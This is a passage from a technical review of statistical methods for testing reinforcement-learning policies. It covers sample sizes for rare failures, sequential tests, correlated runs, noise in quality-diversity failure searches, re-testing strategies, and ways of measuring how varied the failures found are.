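and np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. At p = 0.001, that means about 100,000 runs. For a 95 per cent margin of 10 per cent, it takes about 384,000. Plain repetition soon becomes too expensive as p falls, and testers turn to methods that make the rare events more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards.

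### Statistical model checking of learned policies

Computer scientists call this kind of measurement statistical model checking. A program runs a random system many times, checks each run against a precisely stated property, and estimates the probability that the property holds, with a guarantee on the error. Unlike exhaustive methods, it doesn't have to store or visit every possible state.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) applied this to neural-network policies in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. They used Racetrack, in which a car on a grid can change its speed by one unit in each direction at every step and must reach the finish without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so an action has no effect 20 per cent of the time. The network chooses the action in every state, so only the slipping is random.

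They started the car from each square of the track at zero speed and estimated the probability that it would crash or reach the goal, to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. Colouring each square by its result showed where the policy was dangerous. On the smallest of three tracks, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1. On the other two, they exceeded 0.5 over large areas.

The maps also showed problems that did not appear in the learning curve, the graph of average reward during training that developers usually watch. On one track, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average reward, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped track, a policy trained only from the starting line learned to drive round one side but never the other.

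The number of runs needed per square depended mainly on the policy. Badly trained policies nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always finished, so their estimates settled after few runs. Policies in between took the most runs. This matches the formula for the standard error, in which p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Enlarging the track until the problem had almost 150 million states barely changed the number of runs needed per square, although each run took longer and there were more squares to test. The whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

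This first version needed a formal model of the environment written in a special language, a limitation that *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) pointed out. Most reinforcement-learning environments exist only as simulator code. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues removed the limitation with a tool that works on any environment with the Gymnasium interface. The user chooses properties, such as reaching the goal or hitting an obstacle, and sets either a margin of error or a limit on runs or time.

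In the trials, the tool checked its progress every 1,000 runs, and its target margin for probabilities was 2.5 percentage points. It took 2,000 runs to estimate that an agent in Minigrid, a maze with moving obstacles, reached its goal 49 per cent of the time. Estimating the agent's average discounted reward to within 2.5 per cent of its value took 249,000 runs, because the reward was small on average and varied a lot from run to run, and because the tool used a method with a strict guarantee. An interval based on the normal approximation would have needed roughly 14,000 runs, but without that guarantee.

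Another trial shows the weakness of an absolute margin for rare events. A simulated running robot, Half Cheetah, ended with a negative total reward in 0.9 per cent of runs. The tool counted its target margin of 2.5 percentage points as met after the first 1,000 runs, but that margin is almost three times the rate. The final interval ran from 0.49 to 1.31 per cent, so the rate is still uncertain by a factor of more than two.

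### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of runs in advance can waste runs. If a policy crashes in eight of its first ten, the tester hardly needs another 700 to conclude that it is unsafe. Sequential tests let the tester check the results after each run and stop early.

It is unsafe to recalculate an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, because the width depends on the results. A sample that happens to contain few failures gives a narrow interval, so the tester stops early with an estimate that is too low. With no failures, a normal-approximation interval has zero width and stops the campaign at the first check. For obstacle collisions in Minigrid, PyDSMC reached its target at the first check, after 1,000 runs, with a printed interval of 0.0 to 0.0. Even if none of those runs contained a collision, the true rate could still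 have been as high as 0.3 per cent.

Budde and colleagues show that recalculating the exact interval after each run does not solve the problem either. In their survey of statistical model checkers, ten tools offered automatic stopping for probabilities, but only two of them used a sound method by default. Both used the Hoeffding bound, which is inefficient.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test makes early stopping part of the calculation. It decides whether a failure probability is acceptably low or unacceptably high, and doesn't try to estimate it. The tester first sets four numbers:

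- p₀, a failure probability that is low enough to accept
- p₁, a higher one that the test should reject
- α, the permitted chance of rejecting a policy whose failure probability is p₀
- β, the permitted chance of accepting a policy whose failure probability is p₁

After every run, the tester updates the ratio between the probability of the results so far if p = p₁ and their probability if p = p₀. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the test in this form. It is easier to follow as a running score, the logarithm of the ratio, which starts at zero. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes this version, though with a misprint in the downward step. The correct rules are:

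- After a failure, add ln(p₁/p₀) to the score.
- After a pass, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.
- Stop and reject the policy if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α).
- Stop and accept it if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).
- Otherwise, do another run.

For example, suppose a crash rate of 1 per cent is acceptable, 5 per cent is not, and both error limits are 5 per cent. Each failure adds 1.61 to the score and each pass subtracts 0.041. The test rejects the policy if the score reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the score reaches −2.94. If the policy never fails, the test accepts it after 72 runs. Each failure delays acceptance by about 40 runs. Two failures within the first eight runs are enough to reject the policy.

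A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs 181 runs and rejects the policy if five or more fail. Wald's test takes about 110 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1 per cent and about 80 if it is 5 per cent. ProbTest, set to detect a rate of 5 per cent, accepts a policy after 59 clean runs but rejects it at the first failure. Wald's test needs 13 more clean runs to accept a policy because it tolerates an occasional crash.

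If the true rate lies between p₀ and p₁, the test may give either answer and usually needs more runs. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, call this range the indifference region, because the tester has agreed in advance to accept either answer there. Narrowing it increases the number of runs. The test's stopping boundaries are slightly approximate, but its actual error rates are usually close to the chosen limits and below them. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Håkan Younes's thesis, the limits were 20 and 10 per cent, and 10,000 simulated tests gave actual error rates of at most 17.5 and 8.2 per cent.

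When a tester applies the test to many inputs, the chance of at least one error grows. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* tests many possible rules for choosing actions, and it tightens α and β for each test to keep the chance of any error in the whole set within the limit.

Sequential tests are especially valuable with physical robots, where someone has to reset the scene after each trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that robot evaluations typically have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. When a comparison of two policies is inconclusive, adding trials and repeating the analysis raises the chance of a false positive if the test was designed for a fixed number of trials. For example, a tester who checks at the 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end has about an 8 per cent chance of finding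 a difference that isn't there. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance is about 19 per cent.

The STEP method calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping at each trial, so that the total chance of a false result stays below a set limit. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best existing methods. The reduction was greatest when the policies were hard to tell apart.

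A later method by the same group, N-SCORE, also uses partial credit, such as how much of a task the robot completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check it after every trial and declare the new policy better once it reaches 20. N-SCORE needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed number of trials. Part of the gain came from partial credit, which separates a robot that nearly finishes from one that never moves.

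### When the runs are not independent

The detection formula, the confidence intervals and Wald's test all assume that, for a given p, the runs are independent. Christensen and colleagues make this assumption for repeated runs of a program on the same input. STEP's version is that each trial's starting conditions are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Runs that share a seed are not independent. If every random draw is fixed, repetitions are copies of one run, so the chance of seeing a failure stays at p no matter how many there are. A tester who starts eight simulators in parallel with the same seed and treats the results as eight separate runs is counting one result eight times.

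Partial sharing is harder to notice because the runs look different. Suppose a lander is safe on nine terrains out of ten but crashes in 30 per cent of runs on the tenth, so its overall crash probability is 3 per cent. With a new random terrain for each run, 100 runs have a 95 per cent chance of including a crash. If the tester keeps one random terrain for all 100 runs and varies only the engine noise, the chance is only 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, all 100 landings are safe and the rule of three would put the crash rate below 3 per cent, but that limit applies only to the terrain tested.

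When runs share seeds in groups, statisticians can work out how many independent runs they are worth. If n runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of two runs in the same group, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

[ p(1 − p) / n ] × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ].

In the lander example, ρ is about 0.28. With ten runs on each of ten terrains, the second bracket is about 3.5, so the 100 runs give as precise an estimate as about 29 independent ones. Even unlimited runs on the same ten terrains would give only the precision of about 36 independent runs, so the tester has to add terrains to do better.

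## How does randomness mislead the search, and how should runs be divided among tests?

Noisy scores can cause a failure search to mutate the wrong inputs. Some of the inputs with the worst scores are hard for the policy, and others just had an unlucky run. Running each input several times reduces the noise but leaves fewer runs for new inputs.

### Selection by luck

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 equally hard inputs once each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The lowest score will be about 3.2 below the average, even though that input is no harder than the others and its expected score on a second run is the average. With ten runs per input, the lowest mean score will still be about 1.0 below the average. In both cases, a search that mutates the lowest-scoring inputs selects them by noise alone.

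Real inputs do differ in difficulty. If their true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the noise has standard deviation σ and each input gets n runs, the expected true deviation of an input is its observed deviation multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

With τ = 0.5, σ = 1 and one run each, this factor is 0.2. The lowest of 1,000 scores is about 3.6 below the average, but the true mean score of that input is only about 0.7 below. If the tester instead spends the 1,000 runs on 100 inputs with ten runs each, the input with the lowest measured mean has a true mean about 1.1 below the average. The tester therefore finds a harder input by repeating runs here, despite trying a tenth as many inputs. With less noise (σ = 0.25), the tester finds a harder input with single runs, about 1.4 below the average compared with about 1.2 for ten runs each.

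Luck builds up when a search replaces a stored result only with a better one, because a lucky result stays until an even luckier run beats it. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) describes two kinds of damage this does in MAP-Elites, the most widely used quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best result in each cell of a grid of behaviours. A lucky result can keep a truly better one out of its cell, and it can sit in the wrong cell, so that the archive seems to cover behaviours it doesn't contain. The archives in that paper hold robot controllers, and a lucky controller is one that looked better than it is. Selection works the same way in policy testing, where the archive holds test inputs and a lucky input is one that looked more dangerous than it is.

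Randomness can mislead a guided search so much that it does worse than an unguided one. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compared MAP-Elites with a version that draws new random controllers instead of mutating stored ones. On a simulated two-legged walker, the random version produced the better archive once they had re-run the stored controllers many times. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating similar controllers until one gets a lucky score.

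MDPFuzz would have the same problem in a noisy environment. According to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, it keeps a mutated input if the policy earns less reward on it than on the original. If the two inputs are equally hard, noise alone will make this happen about half the time. MDPFuzz also selects inputs in proportion to their "sensitivity", the absolute difference in reward between an input and a slightly altered copy. Even if the alteration has no effect, the rewards from two independent runs with normal noise of standard deviation σ differ by about 1.13σ on average, so the search would favour inputs whose rewards are noisy.

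Luck still affects the search when the seed is fixed, because the search then favours inputs on which the policy does badly under that seed's random draws. The policy will usually do better on those inputs under other draws.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a tester has B runs, draws inputs at random and runs each one n times. There is enough budget for B/n inputs, and the expected number that fail at least once is

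(B/n) · E[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ],

where E is the average over inputs. This is largest at n = 1. The k-th run of an input reveals its first failure with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is never more than p. A repeat adds nothing to the count if the input has already failed, and if it has passed so far, it is probably one of the safer ones. The first run of a new input has neither handicap.

The previous section's example had 2 per cent of inputs that always fail, 8 per cent that fail with probability 0.3 and 90 per cent that fail with probability 0.01. With 1,000 runs in total, a tester should expect these results:

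| Runs per input | Inputs tested | Inputs that fail at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 5 | 200 | 26 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 100 | 10 | 7 |

Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to discover failures, but they are needed to confirm and rank them and to estimate how often they happen. A tester can get most of the benefit of both single and repeated runs by repeating only the inputs that fail. In the example, about 650 single runs would find about 35 failing inputs, and the other 350 runs would be enough to run each of these ten more times. About 13 of the 35 would always fail, whereas ten runs on each of 100 random inputs would include only two such inputs.

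The tester should leave the first failure out when estimating p, because the input was chosen for having failed. An input that fails once in a hundred runs will usually pass ten repeat runs, and counting the original failure would then give an estimate of 1 in 11, or 9 per cent.

The case for single runs depends on having plenty of new inputs that take no time to set up. If a tester has a fixed library of 50 driving scenarios and 1,000 runs, at least 950 of those runs must be repeats. Set-up time matters with physical robots and with simulators that are slow to load a new map. If setting up an input takes as long as c runs, a budget of B runs covers B/(c + n) inputs at n runs each. With c = 10 in the example above, the expected number of failing inputs is highest at nine or ten runs per input.

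Guided search breaks the derivation in another way, because the scores decide which inputs come next. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, analyse this for searches that work in generations. With λ candidates per generation and k runs of each, a budget of B runs allows about

B / (kλ)

generations. A budget of 5,000 runs and 100 candidates gives 50 generations with single runs but only five with ten runs each. The repeats make each selection more reliable, but the search has fewer chances to build on it.

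The number of repeats needed to rank two candidates correctly grows with the inverse square of the gap between their true scores. For example, if the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the true scores differ by 0.5, each candidate needs 22 runs to bring the chance of a wrong ranking below 5 per cent. If the scores differ by 0.1, each needs about 540. Wang and Lu point out that the most important comparisons are between candidates near the selection cut-off, where gaps are small, and that gaps tend to shrink as the search converges.

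Wang and Lu's method gives each candidate one run and uses a small, capped number of extra runs to measure the noise. It then estimates each candidate's chance of belonging among the best and weights the candidate by that estimate, so a borderline candidate counts partly. A small preliminary check switches this off when the rankings are already reliable. The method gave consistent gains on problems with frequent misranking and tight budgets, including searches for control policies. Wang and Lu did not search for failing inputs, but that search involves the same trade-off between repeating runs and completing more generations.

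### Re-testing during a search

The simplest remedy for lucky results is to run every new candidate a fixed number of times and store it under its average score and average behaviour. With 1,024 runs per generation and 32 runs per candidate, however, a search can try only 32 new candidates per generation. Averaging can also block exploration. Flageat and Cully found that with 256 runs per generation, fixed repeats did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suggest that early controllers which walk only some of the time are useful starting points for better ones, and that averaging rejects them too soon. A search for failures could likewise drop an input that causes failure in one run out of ten, even though a small mutation would make it cause failure every time.

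Adaptive sampling concentrates repeated runs on promising candidates. A new candidate can replace a stored one only after it has had as many runs, and the search drops it early if it looks weak. Each time a stored candidate is compared with a new one, it also gets another run. If its average behaviour now belongs in a different cell, the search moves it there. Each cell keeps several candidates in reserve so that it doesn't become empty. Adaptive sampling is slower because the number of runs each candidate needs depends on the results of others, so a computer can't do them all in parallel.

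Archive-sampling avoids this by re-running everything in the archive once per generation, updating the averages and re-sorting the results, so a lucky result loses its place within a few generations. But a new result with one lucky run can still displace a stored result averaged over many. Flageat and Cully therefore also tried giving each new result the median number of runs among stored results, which produced slightly better archives but took longer. Both versions need enough runs per generation to cover the whole archive.

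Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, remove that requirement by setting aside a fixed share of the runs for re-testing. Each generation of their method, Extract-ME, works as follows:

1. It spends 75 per cent of its runs on new candidates, made by mutating stored results.
2. It removes some stored results from the archive and spends the other 25 per cent on re-running them.
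3. It adds each new score and behaviour to the record for that result and recalculates the averages.
4. It returns the re-tested results to the archive together with the new candidates, under the same rules for all.

Each cell holds up to eight results, but the final archive includes only the best one. The method chooses results for re-testing at random, with a strong preference for those ranked highest in their cells. These are the results the user will receive, and lucky scores are most likely to be among them.

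The experiments covered a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", with 1,024 runs per generation and ten repetitions of each search. To judge the final archives, the researchers replaced the recorded scores and behaviours with true values or, where these were unavailable, with the median of 512 new runs. Extract-ME beat every existing method on the ant and matched the best of them on the other tasks. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task. Archive-sampling did well where it could run, but its archive was too large for the budget on the six-legged robot and the ant. Adaptive sampling did well on the arm but used so many runs for re-testing that it explored too little on the harder tasks.

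A second experiment shows that re-testing can help more than the new candidates it replaces. PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses reinforcement learning to guide some of its mutations, normally tries 128 new controllers per generation. Flageat and colleagues replaced 32 of these with re-tests, keeping the total number of runs the same. The archives improved on all three walking and running tasks.

All these experiments searched for good controllers and used average or median performance as the goal. A tester searching for failures may want a different goal, because averages can hide rare crashes. If a policy scores well in nine runs on an input and crashes in the tenth, the input's average reward may look harmless, and a search that ranks by average would discard it. The tester could instead rank inputs by estimated failure probability, or keep every input that has failed and record how many times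 it was run and how many times it failed. Re-testing would then correct the estimates without deleting rare failures.

### Stale labels and replayed failures

Old results can mislead a search even if they were not selected for chance outcomes, because the policy may have changed since. Some methods learn to predict failures from the policy's training log, which records the starting conditions and outcome of every episode. The early episodes show how an unfinished policy behaved, so an input that caused a failure then may no longer cause one.

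Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DREAMTEST* by re-running logged inputs with the finished policy on three tasks: parking a car, keeping a humanoid robot upright, and steering a car called DonkeyCar round a track.

| Task | Inputs re-run | Verdicts that changed | Failure to pass | Pass to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 2.0% | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 7.9% | 439 | 406 |
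| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 10.0% | 227 | 291 |

The percentages are small because most inputs passed both times. But the published failure rates imply that about three in five recorded failures became passes on Parking and Humanoid, and nearly two in five on DonkeyCar.

Training explains some of these changes, and chance may explain others, since the finished policy was run only once on each input. On Humanoid, almost as many verdicts changed from pass to failure as from failure to pass, which is hard to attribute to improvement alone. Running the finished policy twice on the same inputs would show how many verdicts change by chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that labels from single runs remain noisy.

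Their method, DreamTest, trains a neural network on the log to predict, step by step, what the policy will do and how the environment will respond. For each candidate input, the network generates several imagined episodes and combines them into a failure score, which takes about a millisecond. This repetition improves accuracy, as predictions from only one imagined episode per input were significantly worse on all three tasks. The simulator then runs the 50 most promising inputs once each to confirm the failures.

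The study also found that some searches rediscover failures the tester already has. A genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and selects inputs, can start from the failures in the training log. On DonkeyCar, such a search guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33.0 were exact copies of logged failures and only 3.8 were new. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 newly generated inputs and tested the top 50, it found 12.2 new failures.

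Xu and colleagues therefore judge predictions against both the logged verdicts and verdicts from the finished policy. They count a failure as new only if its input matches no logged failure to four decimal places. DreamTest's best searches found 14.5 new failures per campaign on Parking, compared with 11.2 for the best rival method, 21.5 compared with 17.6 on Humanoid, and 12.2 compared with 6.8 on DonkeyCar. The difference on Humanoid was not statistically significant over ten campaigns. Because a tiny mutation of a known failure still counts as new, the researchers also grouped the failures by behaviour.

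### How many campaigns does a comparison need?

The more a method's count of failures varies between campaigns, the more campaigns a comparison needs. If the counts from two methods have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and their true means differ by D, the number of campaigns per method needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level is roughly

7.85 · (s₁² + s₂²) / D².

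The number of campaigns needed varies widely in the results of Kang and colleagues, who ran five per method. On Bipedal Walker, the gap between MDPFuzz and random testing was several times larger than the spread, so a few campaigns are enough to detect it. In CARLA, MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, and random testing averaged 157 with a standard deviation of about 7. If those figures are close to the true values, the formula gives about 12 campaigns per method. It gives about 37 for separating MDPFuzz from the quality-diversity method, which averaged 195 crashes with a standard deviation of about 133.

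The choice of statistical test also sets a minimum number of campaigns. Kang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by the size and direction of their differences. With five pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so five campaigns cannot show a significant difference on a single task at the 5 per cent level, even if one method wins every time. With ten pairs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. The paper's significance table gives each method one grade across all three tasks, so it doesn't establish that MDPFuzz is better in CARLA specifically.

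The tester also has to decide what to compare, because the method that is best in an average campaign may not be best for someone who plans to run many and keep the best result. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows this for searches in which a language model proposes the mutations. On a geometry problem, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score from a single campaign, but EvoX came out ahead when the researchers took the best score out of 40 campaigns. In failure searches, a tester who intends to pool the failures from ten campaigns should compare pooled results, since a method that finds the same failures each time gains little from repetition.

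### Two verdicts on MDPFuzz

The replicability study advises against using the coverage model that is MDPFuzz's main feature, whereas Kang and colleagues rank MDPFuzz first of six methods. The coverage model estimates how unusual a run's sequence of states is, and MDPFuzz keeps inputs that lead to unusual sequences, even if their reward isn't lower. The replicability study compared the full method with a version called Fuzzer, which leaves the coverage model out. The two evaluations differed in several ways:

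| | *Replicability Study* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per campaign | 5,000 tests, including 1,000 to build the starting pool | 12 hours |
| Campaigns per method | 5 (3 in CARLA) | 5 |
| Tasks | 7 | 3 |
| Rivals of MDPFuzz | Fuzzer, random testing | Random testing, four other guided methods |
| Failures counted | All failing inputs | Distinct crashes on tasks that a second policy completed |

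In the replicability study, Fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and 33 per cent more in CARLA. Both beat random testing on six tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander. Kang and colleagues found that MDPFuzz beat random testing by 2 per cent on Mountain Car, 49 per cent on Bipedal Walker and 85 per cent in CARLA.

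Much of the conflict disappears if Kang and colleagues tested something close to Fuzzer. They cite the replicability study as their reason for using an "updated version" of MDPFuzz, and they attribute its success to how little computation it needs. Their test counts also suggest that it lacked the coverage model. In the replicability study, that model more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA, so a version that included it should have completed fewer than half as many tests as random testing in 12 hours on Bipedal Walker. Their version completed about 359,000, or 81 per cent as many as random testing. Both papers' results would then indicate that a simple mutation search works well, and only the replicability study would have tested whether the coverage model improves it.

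Whether the budget is set in time or in number of tests also affects the ranking. On Bipedal Walker, 5.6 per cent of the quality-diversity method's tests produced a distinct crash, compared with 3.3 per cent for MDPFuzz and 1.8 per cent for random testing. MDPFuzz found the most crashes because it completed almost three times as many tests as the quality-diversity method. If those rates held throughout a campaign, 5,000 tests would give about 278 crashes for the quality-diversity method and 166 for MDPFuzz, reversing their order. A time budget suits a tester who has a fast simulator and a deadline. A test budget is more informative when each run takes so long that the search method's own computing time hardly matters.

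A difference in set-up may also explain why the original MDPFuzz evaluation favoured the coverage model. The replicability team suspects that the original version of Fuzzer still calculated coverage without using it, which would have slowed it down in a 12-hour campaign. The original code also contained errors. For example, in a multi-agent navigation task, it stored the final states of runs in the pool instead of their starting states. When the team repaired the code and repeated the time-limited campaigns three times, Fuzzer won on three of the four original tasks, and MDPFuzz won only in CARLA.

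The CARLA result then reversed in the team's own reimplementation, where Fuzzer led by 33 per cent. Each CARLA result rests on three campaigns per method, and if the counts vary as much as they did for Kang and colleagues, a 33 per cent difference could easily be chance. The 175 per cent lead in ACAS Xu is much larger, but Fuzzer's results also varied widely between campaigns on that task. The evidence on running time is firmer, since the coverage model took more time than the tests on most tasks and did not clearly increase the number of failures found.

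## What happens to the number and variety of failures as each test is run more often?

Running the same test inputs more often can only raise the number of inputs that have failed at least once. The effect on variety depends on how the tester measures it. If the tester logs every failing run separately, extra runs reveal more kinds of failure. If the tester averages the runs of each input and counts the distinct averages, the count usually falls, because some of the variety seen after a single run was noise. Mazouni and colleagues used quality-diversity search first with one fixed run per input and later with several random runs.

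### How quality-diversity search tests a policy

A search that only counts failures can use all its test runs on slight variations of one crash. Quality-diversity search looks for the worst outcome within each kind of behaviour, so the tester must first choose a behaviour descriptor that distinguishes the kinds. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues used the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. If the craft left the screen, they used the last values observed.

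MAP-Elites divides the range of these two numbers into a grid, here of 50 by 50 cells. On the lander it works as follows:

1. Run the policy on 1,000 random starting pushes.
2. For each run, record the verdict, the total reward and the behaviour descriptor.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptor. If it is empty, store the push there. If it already holds a push, keep whichever of the two gave the policy less reward.
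4. Pick stored pushes at random, change them slightly and run the policy on the altered copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of 5,000 runs is gone.
6. Pick out the stored pushes that made the policy fail.

Robotics researchers use the same search to find controllers that earn a high reward, so Mazouni and colleagues had to reverse the goal.

Novelty Search scores each input by the average distance between the behaviour it produces and the three most similar behaviours on record, and favours inputs with high scores. It searches for new behaviour and does not use the reward, so it may find failures that a search for low reward would miss. Mazouni and colleagues ran it with 100 inputs per generation for 50 generations.

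Other methods choose tests by the states they reach. According to Mazouni and colleagues, the method of Tappler and colleagues starts with a depth-first search for a solution to the task, backtracking when it gets stuck. From the states explored, it then retrieves "boundary states", in which the policy is liable to make an unsafe decision. The search can take a lot of computation on a hard task and may not pass through any boundary states. According to the programme of ICTSS (2025), a software-testing conference, Betten and colleagues tried using the grid idea to keep a reusable test suite varied.

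### Results with one run per input

The deterministic study compared MAP-Elites and Novelty Search with random testing and MDPFuzz on the lander, the walker and Taxi. In Taxi, the policy drives around a map of 18 by 13 squares to pick up a passenger and drop them off. A run failed if the policy drove into a wall or took an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger from an empty taxi. The descriptor for Taxi was the number of actions before the pick-up and the number between pick-up and drop-off. For the walker, it was the robot's position relative to the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the run.

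Each method had 5,000 runs per campaign, and the researchers sorted every method's results into the same kind of grid. The table gives the difference from random testing, using medians of ten campaigns.

| | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing inputs, Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Failing inputs, Bipedal Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Failing inputs, Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |
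| Cells reached, Lunar Lander | +14% | up to +20% | about equal |
| Cells reached, Bipedal Walker | about +8% | about equal | about equal |
| Cells reached, Taxi | +7% | about equal | about equal |
| Cells with a failure, Lunar Lander | +189% | +138% | no clear difference |
| Cells with a failure, other two tasks | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Only MAP-Elites found more failing inputs than random testing on every task. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on the lander because its coverage model had unsuitable settings. The team later concluded in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* that the coverage model does not help find more failures, so better settings might not have helped much.

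The evidence for greater variety of failures comes almost entirely from the lander. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failing inputs there as random testing, and these inputs filled nearly three times as many cells. The failures may have been unusually well spread, because extra failures normally start to land in occupied cells. But if failures were so sparse that nearly every one had its own cell, the number of cells would be just another count of failures. On the walker, MAP-Elites found 30 per cent more failing inputs without clearly filling more failing cells.

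Mazouni and colleagues also used a measure that needs no grid, the average distance from each run's final state to the three nearest final states in the same set. Its results differed from the grid-based ones. On the lander, the failures found by quality-diversity search ended up to 30 per cent closer together than those found by random testing. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failing inputs, but their final states were up to 50 per cent further apart. On the walker, Novelty Search spread the final states of all its runs about 7.5 per cent more widely.

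Part of the conflict arises because the distance between points depends on how many there are. If N points evenly fill a region with d dimensions, the distance between neighbours is proportional to N^(−1/d). Tripling the number of points therefore brings neighbours 42 per cent closer together in a two-dimensional region and 31 per cent closer in a three-dimensional one, even though the points cover the same region. The closer final states on the lander may be due only to the larger number of failures. The same effect explains only part of the result on Taxi, because 27 per cent fewer points in a two-dimensional region would increase distances by about 17 per cent, well short of the 50 per cent observed.

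Cell counts tend to make the method with more failures look more varied, while neighbour distances tend to make the method with fewer look more varied. To compare variety alone, a tester can draw the same number of failures at random from each method's results and apply the measure to those samples.

The results also depend on the choice of descriptors. On the walker, the researchers repeated the experiment with four pairs of descriptors, including the force at the joints and how often both feet left the ground. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5 and 30 per cent more failing inputs than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20 per cent fewer to 90 per cent more. Novelty Search uses only the descriptors to guide its search, while MAP-Elites also uses the reward, so a poor choice of descriptors affects Novelty Search more.

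### Describing a test by the spread of its runs

When the random draws vary, a test input no longer has a single place in the grid. The same push might lead to a soft landing left of the pad in seven runs, a crash on the right in two, and an exit from the screen in one. Mazouni and colleagues named this as an important problem for future work in their deterministic study.

In the successor, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni and colleagues run each input several times and use the spread of the results to describe it. They sort inputs by features that any task has. According to OsloMet, the university where Mazouni wrote a doctoral thesis on policy testing, these features are the policy's reliability and the consistency of its actions.

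The researchers compared two quality-diversity methods with an existing policy-testing framework in three environments, varying the descriptor and the number of executions per test. They concluded that quality-diversity search "improves fault diversity without significantly reducing fault discovery", and that it can work with generic descriptors, so it does not always need knowledge of the task. Their claim about the number of failures is more modest than in the earlier paper, where they concluded that the search also found more of them.

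Generic descriptors can separate tests that have the same pass rate. Suppose two pushes each crash the lander in three runs out of ten. With one push, the policy fires the same engines at the same moments every time, and gusts determine whether the lander crashes. With the other, the policy varies between two manoeuvres. A developer would probably look for different causes. However, the grid gives little information about how the policy fails, because a crash to the left of the pad and a crash to the right would fall in the same cell if reliability and consistency were equal. Varied actions may also be correct responses to different gusts rather than a sign of indecision.

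These descriptors depend on the number of runs more directly than touchdown position does. If reliability is the share of runs that pass, n runs allow only n + 1 values. A single run gives 0 or 1, which is the same as the verdict. Ten runs give 11 values, so they can reach at most 11 of the 50 rows in a 50 by 50 grid, or 550 of its 2,500 cells. Making every row reachable takes at least 49 runs per input. A tester who goes from ten runs to 50 could therefore see coverage rise only because reliability can take more values.

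Chance also scatters equally reliable inputs over different rows. If 1,000 inputs all pass 80 per cent of the time, running each one ten times will spread them over about eight of the 11 possible rows. After 100 runs each, the standard error of the pass rate is still 4 percentage points, or two rows.

An estimate of a policy's consistency can be biased as well as noisy. Suppose a tester measures consistency as the share of runs in which the policy takes the most common action in a given situation. If the policy picks between two actions with equal probability, the true value is 50 per cent. But ten runs rarely split evenly, so the estimate averages about 62 per cent. The average is 54 per cent with 100 runs and 100 per cent with a single run, so such a policy looks more consistent the less often the tester runs it.

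Comparing pairs of runs avoids this bias. If the policy chooses action a with probability qₐ, two independent runs agree with probability

Σ qₐ²,

and the share of agreeing pairs has this expected value for any number of runs from two upwards. It is still noisy when there are few runs, but it does not drift as the tester adds more.

### Why variety is harder to measure than a failure rate

If 1,000 inputs get one run each, some will fail by chance and others will pass by chance, but these errors tend to cancel out, so the overall failure rate is right on average. Errors in the count of filled cells mostly add up, because an input that lands in the wrong cell can look like a new kind of behaviour.

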